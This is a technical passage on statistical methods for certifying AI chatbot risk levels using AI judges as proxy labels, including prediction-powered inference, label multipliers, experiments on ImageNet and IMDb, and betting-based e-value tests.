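Adding human labels cannot lower this figure. The upper bound lies above 9.75% with probability at least 90%, so the method certifies an 8% target at most 10% of the time, whatever the sample sizes. With 10,000 unlabelled answers, it would almost never do so, because the bound on the flagged share alone is about 9.4%. The exact bound on human labels certifies the same target 58% of the time with 200 labels, and more often with more labels. The binary method could still certify a stricter threshold, because withheld answers count as neither failures nor false alarms, but the chatbot would then refuse questions it could safely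 answer.

Clipping makes the estimate much more precise, though the quantity being estimated is too high. Einbinder and colleagues prove that clipping never increases the variance of the correction, and here it reduces the variance from 0.0561 to 0.0099.

This trade is worthwhile when false alarms are very rare. Suppose the judge still catches 80% of failures but never flags an acceptable answer. The sum of the two averages is then exactly 5%, and with the same sample sizes and split of δ, the binary method certifies the 8% target about 81% of the time. The method has a realistic chance of certifying this target only if the judge's false alarms make up less than 3% of all answers, which means a false positive rate below about 3.2%.

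### Image classification with few labels

Einbinder and colleagues tested both methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The system returns a set of possible classes for each image, and the loss is 1 if the true class is missing from the set. Each class gets a score, lower for likelier classes, and the set contains every class scoring at or below the threshold. The scan starts with the largest sets and shrinks them step by step. The target level was 15% with δ = 0.1, so the sets should contain the true class at least 85% of the time in at least 90% of calibrations.

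ResNet-50, an image classifier with an accuracy of about 81%, computed the scores. It also served as the proxy: its most likely class stood in for the human label. Einbinder and colleagues split 50,000 images at random, 100 times, into 25,000 for testing and 25,000 for calibration, and varied how many of the calibration images kept their human labels. They compared five procedures:

| Procedure | Result on ImageNet |
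|---|---|
| Exact bound, human labels only | Met the guarantee, but with cautious and variable thresholds when labels were few |
| Binary method | Met the guarantee; the best valid method with few labels |
| General method, WSR bound | Met the guarantee; cautious with few labels, and tended to be the best valid method as labels increased |
| General method, normal approximation | Less cautious, but not always valid |
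| Human and proxy labels pooled | Broke the guarantee |

The binary method stopped outperforming the general method at roughly a few thousand labels. With that many labels, the range matters less, and the general method benefits from combining the noise of the two samples instead of adding two margins.

With 130 labels, the normal approximation produced sets that fell below 85% coverage in 18% of the splits, more than the allowed 10%. The excess is probably not due to chance, because if the true rate were 10%, 18 or more misses in 100 independent splits would occur only about 1% of the time. However, these splits were not fully independent, since they reused the same images.

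Clipping did no harm in this experiment because the proxy loss was 1 only when the true loss was also 1. ResNet-50's most likely class has the lowest score, so it is the last to leave the set as the threshold tightens. If it is missing, the set is empty, so the true class is missing too.

The same fact limits what the experiment can show about judges. The proxy loss is 1 only when the set is empty, which can happen because the score includes a random element. This is like a chatbot judge that flags only blank replies. An empty set always misses the true class, so counting these failures requires no labels of any kind. The unlabelled images contributed only a precise estimate of how often sets were empty.

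It also explains why pooling did so badly. For the pooled procedure, Einbinder and colleagues removed the random element, so each set always contains at least the most likely class. They meant this to make the procedure more cautious, but it also makes the proxy loss 0 for every image. With 130 human labels among 25,000 images, the pooled risk estimate can therefore never exceed 130/25,000, or about 0.5%. The scan would continue until each set held a single class, which is right only 81% of the time.

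In a second test, Einbinder and colleagues kept 130 human labels and gradually replaced the proxy's wrong labels with the true ones. As the proxy became more accurate, the binary method's coverage varied less between splits and came closer to 85%, and the sets became smaller. The guarantee held at every accuracy level. Some excess caution remained even when the proxy was very accurate. They attribute this to splitting δ, but the smaller δ₂ can account for very little of it. Even if the proxy makes no errors on 130 labelled images, the exact bound on its rate of missed failures is 1.8%, and using the whole δ for this bound would lower it by less than 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the margin remains because 130 labels are too few to rule out a small error rate in the proxy.

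### Stopping early on film reviews

The other experiment used film reviews from IMDb. A small language model, Phi-3-Mini, read each review in steps and judged whether it was positive or negative. To save computing time, it could stop once its confidence passed a threshold, with a separate threshold for each step. The loss was 1 if the model would have been right after reading the whole review but was wrong when it stopped early.

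Einbinder and colleagues limited this risk to 10% with δ = 0.01. The limit applied separately to the reviews on which the model had stopped by each step, so that good results on long readings could not offset bad results on short ones. This makes labels scarce, because only reviews on which the model has already stopped count towards the bound. The researchers also used half of the labels to choose candidate thresholds, which left 150 for calibration in one run and 2,000 in the other. Phi-3-Mini, which was right about 93% of the time, supplied proxy labels for another 50,000 reviews.

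With 300 labels, the binary method stopped earlier than human labels alone at most steps, and its results varied less. The general method with the WSR bound never stopped early, and the cap on its bets is enough to explain this. To rule out a risk of 10%, the evidence has to reach 1/δ = 100, and each review on which human and proxy agree multiplies it by at most 1 + 0.1/3. Reaching 100 therefore takes at least 141 reviews, even if they agree on every one. Only 150 were available, so the model would have had to stop early on nearly all of them before the method could certify one early step. The exact bound on human labels can rule out the same risk with only 44 reviews if none of them is a failure.

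With 4,000 labels, the binary method lost its advantage. The general method with the WSR bound stopped earlier than calibration with human labels alone and performed about as well as the normal approximation. The normal approximation had stopped earliest with 300 labels, though without a finite-sample guarantee. All methods controlled the loss of accuracy in both runs.

The binary method probably falls because of how the proxy and true losses are related here. Phi-3-Mini supplied both the predictions and the proxy labels. If the proxy label is the model's verdict on the full review, the proxy loss is 1 whenever stopping early changes the verdict, while the true loss is 1 only when the change is from right to wrong. The proxy loss then never misses a failure, but it gives a false alarm whenever reading on would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Clipping keeps these false alarms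 in the bound, and more labels do not remove them.

On this reading, the binary method would not need human labels for calibration. The risk never exceeds the rate of changed verdicts, and 50,000 unlabelled reviews are enough to bound that rate tightly. Missed failures cannot occur, but the method still adds a bound for them, which is at least 3.1 percentage points with 150 labelled reviews.

In both experiments, the proxy was the system's own model. It could only miss failures on ImageNet and could probably only exaggerate them on IMDb. A separate judge like the one in the running example makes both kinds of error, and neither experiment tests the methods in that case.

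### An exact bound for three values

Einbinder and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate proxy may not improve on human labels alone, and suggest looking for better proxy labels than the model's most likely prediction. They also list as a limitation the assumption that all cases come from the same population.

They also propose that future work find an exact upper bound for a variable with three possible values, such as L − L̃. Clipping is necessary only because they had no such bound.

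Biostatisticians already have such a bound for matched-pair studies, in which each pair can favour the treatment, favour the control or show no difference. It is a confidence limit for the difference between the rates of the first two outcomes. The same mathematics applies here, with missed failures in place of pairs that favour one side and false alarms in place of pairs that favour the other. *ExactCIdiff* (Shan and Wang, 2013) provides software for exact one-sided limits that Wang had published a year earlier. For 32 pairs, of which 9 favoured one side and 3 the other, the estimated difference is 18.75 percentage points and the exact 95% upper limit is 36.2.

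The method ranks every possible result from the most to the least extreme. For each, it finds the limit that remains valid however often the two labels disagree. This takes a lot of computing because the number of possible results grows with the square of the sample size, from 561 for 32 pairs to 20,301 for 200. Shan and Wang's software is about 60 times faster than Wang's original code, but they still recommend it only for small to medium samples, where the general method works least well. The ranking depends only on the sample size and the failure probability, so a user who tries many thresholds on the same labelled cases could compute it once and reuse it.

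If this bound replaced the clipped one, the user would still split δ and add a separate bound for the proxy's average, but false alarms would cancel out again. By a normal approximation, the upper bound for a typical sample in the running example would fall from 12.1% to roughly 8%. Human labels alone give 7.6%, so even an exact three-valued bound would not make this judge worth using at full weight.

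## How errors in the proxy affect power

As long as the user fixes the weight in advance and uses a valid bound, a poor judge cannot raise the chance of certifying an unsafe setting above δ. Its errors affect only the power, and therefore how many human labels the user needs. The effect on power depends on the correlation between the proxy loss and the true loss. Reports on AI judges more often give an agreement rate or an average bias, neither of which can replace the correlation.

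### Bias, agreement and correlation

The average bias is E[L̃] − E[L], the gap between the proxy's average and the true risk. The agreement rate is the share of cases on which proxy and human give the same label. The correlation, ρ, measures how closely the two losses rise and fall together from case to case:

ρ = Cov(L, L̃) / √(Var(L) × Var(L̃)).

The judge in the running example has a bias of 8.75% − 5% = 3.75 percentage points, an agreement rate of 94.25% and a correlation of 0.58. In extreme cases, a judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

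Suppose humans grade the harm in each answer from 0 to 0.8, and a proxy adds 0.2 to every grade. The proxy's bias is large, but the difference between the human and proxy grades, L − L̃, is always −0.2, so the correction has no noise. With 10,000 unlabelled answers, the corrected estimate is as precise as if humans had graded all of them.

If humans flag 5% of answers, a judge that flags 5% at random has no bias and agrees with them 90.5% of the time (0.05² + 0.95²). Its verdicts are still useless, because they are unrelated to which answers are bad. The lack of bias doesn't help, because the user doesn't know about it and still has to estimate the bias from the human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that an unbiased but useless judge can exist at any agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%.

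A judge that labels everything "safe" has even higher agreement, at 95%. Its average is zero on both samples, so the corrected estimate is the average of the human labels, whatever the weight.

A judge that gives the wrong verdict every time has a correlation of −1. With a weight of −1, it would be as useful as a judge that is always right. However, van der Laan and van der Laan (2026) note in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* that the standard software for PPI does not allow negative weights.

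To correct for how common acceptable answers are, Dorner and colleagues suggest using balanced agreement instead, which is the average of the true positive rate and the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes. The random judge and the one that labels every answer "safe" both score 50%, and the judge in the running example scores 87.5%. This is a better measure, but it only loosely constrains ρ² when failures are rare. By their formula, a balanced agreement of 87.5% and a failure rate of 5% are consistent with any ρ² between 0.11 and 0.75.

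Bias matters to anyone who uses the judge's scores without a correction, even when agreement is high. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between groups with no true difference. In one setting, tests on a biased judge's raw yes-or-no scores found a difference about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The judge's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect".

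### The label multiplier

At the best weight, the variance per label is Var(L) − w* Cov(L, L̃). Substituting the formula for w* gives

Var(L) − Cov(L, L̃)² / [Var(L̃)(1 + n/N)] = Var(L) × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)].

To match the corrected estimate, the labels-only average would need more labels by a factor of 1/[1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)], which for large N becomes

1/(1 − ρ²).

In the running example, ρ² is 0.335 and the multiplier is 1.5. If the judge still catches 80% of failures but its false positive rate falls from 5% to 1%, ρ² rises to 0.63 and the multiplier rises to 2.7.

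| Proxy | Average bias | Agreement | ρ | Multiplier for large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.2 to every loss | +20 points | 0% | 1 | no limit |
| Flags 5% of answers at random | 0 | 90.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Always says "safe" | −5 points | 95% | undefined | 1 |
| Catches 80%, false positive rate 5% | +3.75 points | 94.25% | 0.58 | 1.5 |
| Catches 80%, false positive rate 1% | −0.05 points | 98.05% | 0.79 | 2.7 |

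With 200 human labels and 10,000 unlabelled answers, the normal approximation gives a power for the 8% target of 75% with no judge, 86% with the original judge and 97% with the more accurate judge. Using the more accurate judge with 75 labels gives the same precision as using 200 labels alone.

The multiplier grows slowly with the correlation ρ at first and then steeply. It is 1.1 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 at 0.5, 2.0 at 0.7 and 5.3 at 0.9. Collecting more proxy labels does not change ρ, so the multiplier has a ceiling for any imperfect proxy. An unlabelled sample ten times the size of the labelled one achieves 91% of the possible reduction in variance, and one a hundred times the size achieves 99%.

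Arawjo simulated several common tests and compared their power with that of tests on human labels alone. At ρ² = 0.4, the average multiplier was 1.57, close to the theory. At ρ² = 0.2, the multiplier was 1.06 in the worst setting. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. The judge in the running example has a ρ² of 0.335, which is between these two thresholds.

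The multiplier describes only variance. The finite-sample bounds for the corrected estimate also depend on the estimate's range, and with a few hundred labels this dependence can cancel the whole gain from lower variance.

### Why false alarms matter most when failures are rare

For yes-or-no verdicts, ρ² is the product of two simple differences. Split its definition into Cov/Var(L̃) times Cov/Var(L). The first factor is how much a flag raises the probability of failure, 44.6 percentage points in the running example. The second is the same quantity with judge and human exchanged, that is, how much a failure raises the probability of a flag:

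ρ² = [P(failure | flag) − P(failure | pass)] × (TPR − FPR).

For the running example this is 0.446 × 0.75 = 0.335.

Lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 1% changes the first factor much more than the second, which rises only from 0.75 to 0.79. Among 10,000 answers, false alarms drop from 475 to 95 while the judge still catches 400 failures, so the share of flags that are correct rises from 46% to 81%. Because there are 19 acceptable answers for every bad one, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point adds 95 wrong flags, while lowering the true positive rate by one point loses only 5 correct ones.

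The table gives the multiplier for large N at several failure rates. It compares making the original judge catch every failure with cutting its false positive rate to 1%.

| Answers that fail | Original judge (TPR 80%, FPR 5%) | Catches every failure (TPR 100%, FPR 5%) | Fewer false alarms (TPR 80%, FPR 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.29 | 4.80 | 3.50 |
| 5% | 1.50 | 1.95 | 2.70 |
| 1% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.54 |
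| 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |

When 20% of answers fail, catching every failure helps more than cutting false alarms, but the reverse is true when 5% or fewer fail. At a failure rate of 0.1%, none of these judges is much use, because even one with a false positive rate of 1% would raise about 100 false alarms for every 8 failures it caught.

A judge's errors matter more when the risk limit is strict. Certifying a 0.1% limit takes at least 2,302 human labels. A judge that would nearly triple the value of human labels at a 5% failure rate increases their value by only 6% at 0.1%. To be useful at the lower rate, a judge needs a false positive rate well below the failure rate.

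### Why the multiplier changes with the threshold

A stricter threshold makes released failures rarer, which corresponds to a lower row of the table. Suppose that at some threshold the chatbot releases 80% of its answers, and released failures make up 1% of all questions. The proxy loss is now 1 only if the chatbot releases the answer and the judge flags it. If the judge has the same error rates on released answers as on the rest, the multiplier falls from 1.5 to 1.14. The judge therefore helps least at the strict thresholds where the scan starts and a refusal does the most harm.

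The error rates will probably change as well. Failures that get past a strict threshold are those the safety score rated highly, and a judge built on a similar model may miss many of them for the same reason. If it catches only 40% of the released failures, the multiplier is 1.03. But the threshold may also withhold most of the odd but harmless answers that trigger false alarms. If the false positive rate on released answers falls to 1% and the judge still catches 80% of failures, the multiplier rises to 1.66. A correlation measured on all the chatbot's answers is therefore a poor guide to how much the judge will help at a strict threshold.

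### When a judge cannot halve the number of labels

Dorner and colleagues prove a general limit on the savings from a judge that is no more accurate than the system it checks. The result rests on four premises:

1. The true label and the judge's verdict are both yes or no.
2. Humans label a random sample of cases. The judge gives verdicts on these cases and on any number of others.
3. The estimate is unbiased whatever the failure rate and the judge's error rates, and it uses only labels and verdicts, with no information about the content of each case.
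4. The judge agrees with the humans at least half the time, but no more often than the system succeeds.

The first three premises imply that no estimate has a lower variance than the corrected estimate at its best weight, so the multiplier cannot exceed 1/(1 − ρ²). The fourth premise implies that ρ² is at most 0.5. These two bounds limit the multiplier to 2, so using the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts it supplies.

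The 0.5 follows from the formula for ρ². Failures the judge misses count as both system failures and judge errors. The remaining system failures are those the judge catches, and its remaining errors are false alarms. So if the judge errs at least as often as the system fails, it raises at least as many false alarms as it catches failures, and at most half of its flags are right. For any judge that flags failures more often than acceptable answers, the first factor of ρ² is then at most 0.5 and the second at most 1, so ρ² is at most 0.5. The requirement of 50% agreement excludes judges that are useful because they are reliably wrong.

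In the running example, the chatbot succeeds on 95% of questions and the judge agrees with the humans on 94.25%. The fourth premise holds, and the multiplier is 1.5, which is below the limit. A judge that caught all 500 failures in 10,000 answers but raised 500 false alarms would also satisfy the premise, and its multiplier would be 1.9.

With a false positive rate of 1%, agreement rises to 98.05%, above the chatbot's 95%, so the theorem's premise fails and a multiplier of 2.7 does not contradict it. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to this case. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the system, with ε below 1, the multiplier is at most 2/ε. This judge errs on 1.95% of answers and the chatbot on 5%, so ε is 0.39 and the limit is 5.1.

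The limit on the multiplier can be much lower when the judge and the evaluated model make the same mistakes. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that answers yes-or-no questions itself and marks the model right if their answers match. If the model gets right everything that the judge gets right, the judge is wrong whenever the model is wrong. Their answers then match, so the judge marks all of the model's wrong answers as right, and the multiplier is at most 1.125.

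How much the theorem restricts users in practice depends on whether the fourth premise holds. Dorner and colleagues have in mind newly released models that outperform every available judge, on tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. But checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it, for example when the judge has a reference document that the chatbot lacked. The premise is harder to avoid when failures are rare, because a judge that is more accurate than a chatbot that fails once in a thousand answers must agree with humans more than 99.9% of the time. The theorem also doesn't apply to a user who already knows the judge's error rates from other data, since premise 3 then fails.

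Dorner and colleagues also computed the multiplier from real correlations, using leading models of 2024 as judges. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, each judge's own answers replaced the answer key. The multiplier was below 2, often well below, except when the strongest models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where human experts and GPT-4 compared pairs of chatbot replies, the multiplier stayed below 2 for all six models but came close for some. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

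These figures assume the best weight and unlimited unlabelled data, so actual savings would be smaller. Today's judges are much better, but so are the systems they check, and the limit depends only on how the two compare.

### The cost of estimating the weight

The multiplier 1/(1 − ρ²) assumes that the user knows the best weight. Estimating it from the labelled cases adds noise, and Mani and colleagues work out when this noise outweighs the benefit. If the true and proxy labels are normally distributed and N is very large, the corrected estimate is more precise than the labels-only average only if

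|ρ| > 1/√(n − 2).

With cross-fitting, the minimum rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2). For 20 labels, the minimum is 0.24 without cross-fitting and 0.35 with it. For 200 labels, it is 0.07 without and 0.10 with. A proxy unrelated to the truth multiplies the variance of a cross-fitted estimate by 1 + 2/(n − 2), an increase of 11% with 20 labels but only 1% with 200.

Real data can require more labels than the rule for normal data suggests. For the AlphaFold data, which has a correlation of 0.81, the rule requires 8 labels with cross-fitting, but the estimate began to beat human labels alone only at about 20.

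Rare failures make the gap larger. For the judge in the running example, the rule for normal data gives a minimum of 10 labels. Mani and colleagues also derive an exact variance formula that holds for any distribution, and it gives a minimum of 64. A sample of 10 answers will usually contain no failures, so it can hardly show how well the judge detects them, and even a sample of 64 will contain only about three.

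The more accurate judge, with its 1% false positive rate, needs 80 labels by the same formula. The estimated weight depends mainly on the few failures a judge catches, and this judge catches no more than the original. With 200 labels, cross-fitting achieves a multiplier of 1.3 out of a possible 1.5 for the original judge, but only 1.6 out of a possible 2.7 for the more accurate one. Setting w = 1 without looking at the labels works much better for the more accurate judge, giving a multiplier of 2.4.

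Mani and colleagues recommend writing down a plausible range for the proxy's quality before choosing a method, then calculating which method does best over that range. For rare failures, a weight fixed in advance will often come out best in this calculation.

### A measured gain in search ranking

Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, measured how much a language-model judge helps when human labels are very scarce. They estimated the share of a shopping site's top four search results that are relevant to the customer's query. The data came from ESCI, a public collection of Amazon searches whose results humans had already labelled. They used human labels for 30 queries and verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet, released in 2024, for 60,000 more.

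With the 30 human-labelled queries alone, the standard error was 4.45 percentage points. Adding the judge reduced it to 3.50. The variance fell by a factor of (4.45/3.50)², or about 1.6, so the 30 queries gave the same precision as about 48 human-labelled queries would alone. Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model that cost $79 to run instead of $946, reduced the standard error to 3.86, a factor of 1.3 in variance. A specialised ranking model with poorly calibrated scores reduced it only to 4.26, a factor of 1.1.

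A gain of this size is plausible for a decent judge, but the evidence for it is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Another table in the same paper gives a standard error of 4.45 for Sonnet with the same 30 labels and 60,000 queries, which would be no gain. The error in that table also rises with the amount of unlabelled data, from 3.45 with 300 queries to 3.67 with 3,000, although more unlabelled data should never increase the error at a well-chosen weight. Some of this may be noise, because the paper's plots use 50 random draws of the labelled sample, and a standard error computed from 50 draws is itself uncertain by about 10%.

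Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, also tested the method in production and reports that it identified the best of three versions of a search system from 100 human-labelled queries. An experiment on real customers confirmed the choice. However, the full results show that the human labels alone would have led to the same decision. The winning version ranked first in all six comparisons (two definitions of relevance at three list lengths) when only human labels were used, but in just three when the corrected estimates were used. The corrected estimates used a fixed weight of 0.95, which may have been too high for this judge.

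### The best possible proxy

The best proxy predicts the average true loss among all cases that look the same to it, so it does not have to guess each label correctly. This average is written E[L | X], where L is the true loss and X is everything the proxy can observe about a case, such as the question and the answer. For a yes-or-no loss, it is the probability of failure. Lee and Kim prove that with this proxy the corrected estimate reaches the lowest variance that any well-behaved method can achieve in large samples.

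To see why, split the correction L − L̃ into the unpredictable part of the loss, L − E[L | X], and the proxy's distance from the ideal, L̃ − E[L | X]. The two are uncorrelated, so at full weight and for large N,

variance per label = E[Var(L | X)] + Var(L̃ − E[L | X]).

The second term is the penalty for using an imperfect proxy. It is zero if the proxy differs from the ideal by the same amount in every case, so adding 0.2 to every loss does no harm. Van der Laan and van der Laan give a version of this formula for any ratio of labelled to unlabelled cases.

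The first term limits how much any proxy can help. Suppose 10% of the chatbot's answers are borderline, so a human reviewer is equally likely to accept or reject each one, and reviewers accept all the others. The failure rate is 5%, as before. But the unpredictable variance is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so even a perfect proxy has a multiplier of only 0.0475/0.025 = 1.9. Here, clearer instructions for the reviewers may save more labels than a better judge.

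A probability can be much more useful than a verdict. Suppose the judge in the running example also labels each flag confident or tentative. Of its 875 flags per 10,000 answers, 425 are confident, of which 340 are real failures, and 450 are tentative, of which 60 are real failures. The ideal proxy loss given this information is 80% for a confident flag, 13% for a tentative one and 1.1% for a pass. Using these values raises the multiplier from 1.5 to 2.2, even though the verdicts are unchanged. Dorner and colleagues saw the same effect on MMLU, where using a judge's probabilities instead of its chosen answers consistently increased the savings.

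The probabilities that a language model reports are often unreliable, so the user may first have to recalibrate them by replacing each score with the failure rate observed at that score. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2025), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, point out that recalibration can also add information the judge did not use. If the judge's flags are usually right on questions about drug doses but usually wrong on those about diet, the proxy loss for a flag should depend on the topic.

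If the judge gives only a verdict and the user has no other information, recalibration adds nothing to a well-chosen weight. For graded scores, van der Laan and van der Laan study isotonic regression, which fits any curve that never falls as the score rises. In large samples it gives the lowest variance of all such curves, but they consider a straight line, which is essentially PPI++, more stable when labels are few. A sample of 200 answers with about ten failures gives very little information about the shape of a curve. As with the weight, the user should fit the curve on older or separate labels.

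Combining several judges is a less promising way to improve the proxy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine language models made the same mistakes, mainly on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, and their majority vote was no more accurate than the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. The number of judges that flag an answer could still serve as a rough probability of failure, but it would be low for failures that they all miss.

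## Tests that learn how much to rely on the proxy

A good proxy weight reduces the number of human labels needed, but the user cannot choose it well without knowing how good the judge is. Estimating the weight from the calibration labels invalidates the proof of an exact bound. Testing by betting avoids this problem because it takes the labelled cases one at a time, so the user can set the weight for each case using the earlier ones. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) developed this kind of test for averages of bounded quantities and used it to derive the WSR bound.

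### Betting that a threshold is safe

To test one threshold, the user plays an imaginary game with a starting wealth of 1. Before looking at each labelled case, the user fixes a bet, b, of zero or more. The case then supplies a value q, an unbiased estimate of the risk, and multiplies the wealth by

1 − b(q − α).

The user certifies the threshold once the wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 10 for δ = 0.1. In the simplest version, q is L, the human-labelled loss. Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) call this version R-Eval in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*.

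Take the chatbot without a threshold, a target of 8% and a constant bet of 0.4. An acceptable answer multiplies the wealth by 1 − 0.4 × (0 − 0.08) = 1.032, and a failure multiplies it by 1 − 0.4 × (1 − 0.08) = 0.632. Three rounds might go like this:

| Case | Human label | Factor | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | 1.032 | 1.032 |
| 2 | Acceptable | 1.032 | 1.065 |
| 3 | Failure | 0.632 | 0.673 |

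Making up for one failure takes about 15 acceptable answers. If the humans find no failures, the wealth reaches 10 after 74 cases. A larger bet gets there sooner but loses more on each failure. The largest bet allowed is just under 1/(M − α), where M is the highest value q can take, because a larger one could make the wealth negative. With human labels, this cap is 1.087. A user who bets that much can certify the target after 28 cases without a failure, but a single failure wipes out nearly everything. (The WSR bound needs a lower cap because it combines tests of many candidate risks, and their results have to be consistent.)

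### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose the threshold is unsafe, so its true risk R is above α. If the user fixes b before seeing the next case, then whatever has happened so far, the next factor has an expected value of 1 − b(R − α), which is at most 1. The wealth's expected value therefore never exceeds 1 under any betting strategy. Because the wealth is also never negative, it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Otherwise, those occasions alone would push its average above 1. Statisticians call a nonnegative measure of evidence an e-value if its average is at most 1 when the threshold is unsafe.

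The argument also covers a user who checks the wealth after every label. If this user stops playing the moment the wealth reaches 1/δ, the final wealth still averages at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. The user can therefore stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, or collect more labels if it isn't.

Ordinary bounds do not allow this. Suppose a user applies the exact binomial bound after 28 labels and, if the chatbot doesn't pass, again after 200. A chatbot with a risk just above 8% would pass one of these two tests about 15% of the time, more often than the 10% that δ permits.

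A test that allows stopping at any time has less power at a fixed sample size. For a chatbot that fails 5% of the time, the betting test's wealth reaches 10 within 200 labels in about 41% of calibrations with a constant bet of 0.4. The exact bound, applied once to all 200 labels, certifies the same chatbot 58% of the time. However, the betting test can continue with more labels after the 200th.

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, describe another use of this freedom. Their test assigns most new cases to whichever setting has the most evidence so far. On a simulated wireless network with 20 candidate settings, it needed about 335 test runs to find half the number of safe settings that uniform random testing found in 2,000 runs. A poor rule for choosing what to test next slows the search, but the guarantee still holds.

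### How a proxy changes the growth of wealth

Nothing in the proof requires q to be a human label. It needs only an unbiased estimate of the risk with a known range, and the block values of Einbinder and colleagues qualify. For each labelled case, with proxy weight w,

q = w × (average of L̃ over the attached block) + L − w × L̃.

This q lies between −w and 1 + w, so the cap on the bet falls to 1/(1 + w − α). Park and colleagues use the name R-AutoEval for the test with w = 1.

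At full weight, the wealth changes mainly when the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge flags 4 of the 50 answers in a block, or 8%. If the human and the judge agree on the labelled answer, q is 0.08, which equals the target, so the wealth doesn't change. With a bet of 0.4, a missed failure multiplies the wealth by 0.6 and a false alarm multiplies it by 1.4. False alarms raise the wealth because they are evidence that the judge's 8% is too high.

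The growth rate, g, is the expected logarithm of the factor at the best constant bet. Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan (2025), in *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests*, prove that a safe setting needs at least ln(1/δ)/g labels on average, whatever rule the user follows for the bets. For the running example, with a true risk of 5%, a target of 8% and blocks of 50, this gives:

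| Values used for q | Best bet | Growth rate g | Minimum average number of labels, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.41 | 0.0070 | 330 |
| Judge that flags 5% of answers at random, w = 1 | 0.29 | 0.0045 | 509 |
| Judge in the running example, w = 1 | 0.52 | 0.0084 | 273 |
| Same judge, w = 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.0107 | 214 |
| Same judge, w = 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.0110 | 209 |

The random judge slows the growth of wealth by a third, so a user who relied on it fully would need at least 509 labels on average instead of 330.

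The judge in the running example speeds up growth even at full weight, although it makes the estimate noisier. Park and colleagues approximate the number of labels by a formula that depends on q only through its mean and variance:

1/g ≈ 2 × (1 + Var(q)/(α − R)²).

This formula predicts that the test would need about 248 labels with human labels alone and about 300 with the judge at full weight, but the judge at full weight actually needs fewer. The formula is wrong because it ignores whether large changes in wealth are gains or losses. With human labels alone, every large change is a loss, because each failure cuts the wealth by more than a third. With the judge at full weight, the four in five failures that it catches barely reduce the wealth, and labelled false alarms bring large gains. For the same reason, the best weight for betting here is about 0.6, higher than the 0.44 that minimises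 the variance.

### Running several weights side by side

R-AutoEval+, the method that Park and colleagues propose, does not require the user to pick a weight. It works as follows:

1. Before seeing any labels, fix a list of proxy weights that includes 0 and 1, for example ten evenly spaced values. Open one account for each and divide the starting wealth of 1 among them, usually equally.
2. For each account, choose a bet using only the cases already seen.
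3. Take the next labelled case and its block. Compute q once for each weight, and multiply each account's balance by its own factor.
4. Add up the balances. If the total has reached 1/δ, certify the threshold. Otherwise return to step 2.

Park and colleagues describe the same procedure as a single pool of wealth. In each round, the user stakes a share of the pool on every weight, in proportion to what bets on that weight have earned so far. Both descriptions give the same total wealth.

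Suppose two accounts, w = 0 and w = 1, each start with half of the wealth and bet 0.4. The first labelled answer is a false alarm, and the judge flags 4 of the 50 answers in its block. The w = 0 account grows by a factor of 1.032 to 0.516, and the w = 1 account grows by a factor of 1.4 to 0.7. The total is now 1.216, with 58% in the account that relies on the judge. If the next case is a failure that the judge missed, again with 4 flags in the block, the balances fall to 0.326 and 0.42, for a total of 0.746. The pooled description gives the same result. Weighting each account's factor by its share of the wealth gives 0.42 × 0.632 + 0.58 × 0.6 = 0.61, and 1.216 × 0.61 is about 0.75.

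### Why learning from the same labels is allowed here

The method can be viewed as a set of separate accounts. The user fixes every weight in advance, so the method doesn't estimate any, and the user never moves money between accounts. If the threshold is unsafe, the expected balance of each account is at most its starting balance, so the expected total is at most 1. The total is therefore an e-value, and the guarantee holds for any number of labels and any judge.

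The pooled description leads to the same conclusion, because the shares depend only on earlier cases and each case's factor therefore still has an expected value of at most 1 given the past. In PPI++, by contrast, a case's label helps set the weight applied to that same case.

When a user scans several thresholds, each threshold gets its own set of accounts, so the user doesn't have to guess a weight for each threshold. The fixed-order scan works as before, and a threshold passes if its total wealth reaches 1/δ at any point in the sample.

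The bets depend on the order of the labelled cases, so the result can too. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that averaging the final wealth over many random orderings still gives a valid e-value, but the user can then no longer stop early. They report that, in their experience, averaging neither helped nor hurt.

### What the efficiency theorem promises

Park and colleagues prove that R-AutoEval+ needs, in a certain limit, no more human labels than the best weight on its list. Write g(w) for the growth rate at weight w. The theorem states that as δ approaches zero,

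(average number of labels to certify a safe setting) / ln(1/δ)

has a limit no greater than the smallest value of 1/g(w) on the list. Since the list includes 0 and 1, the limit is at least as good as for R-Eval and R-AutoEval. It is strictly better if some weight in between makes the wealth grow faster.

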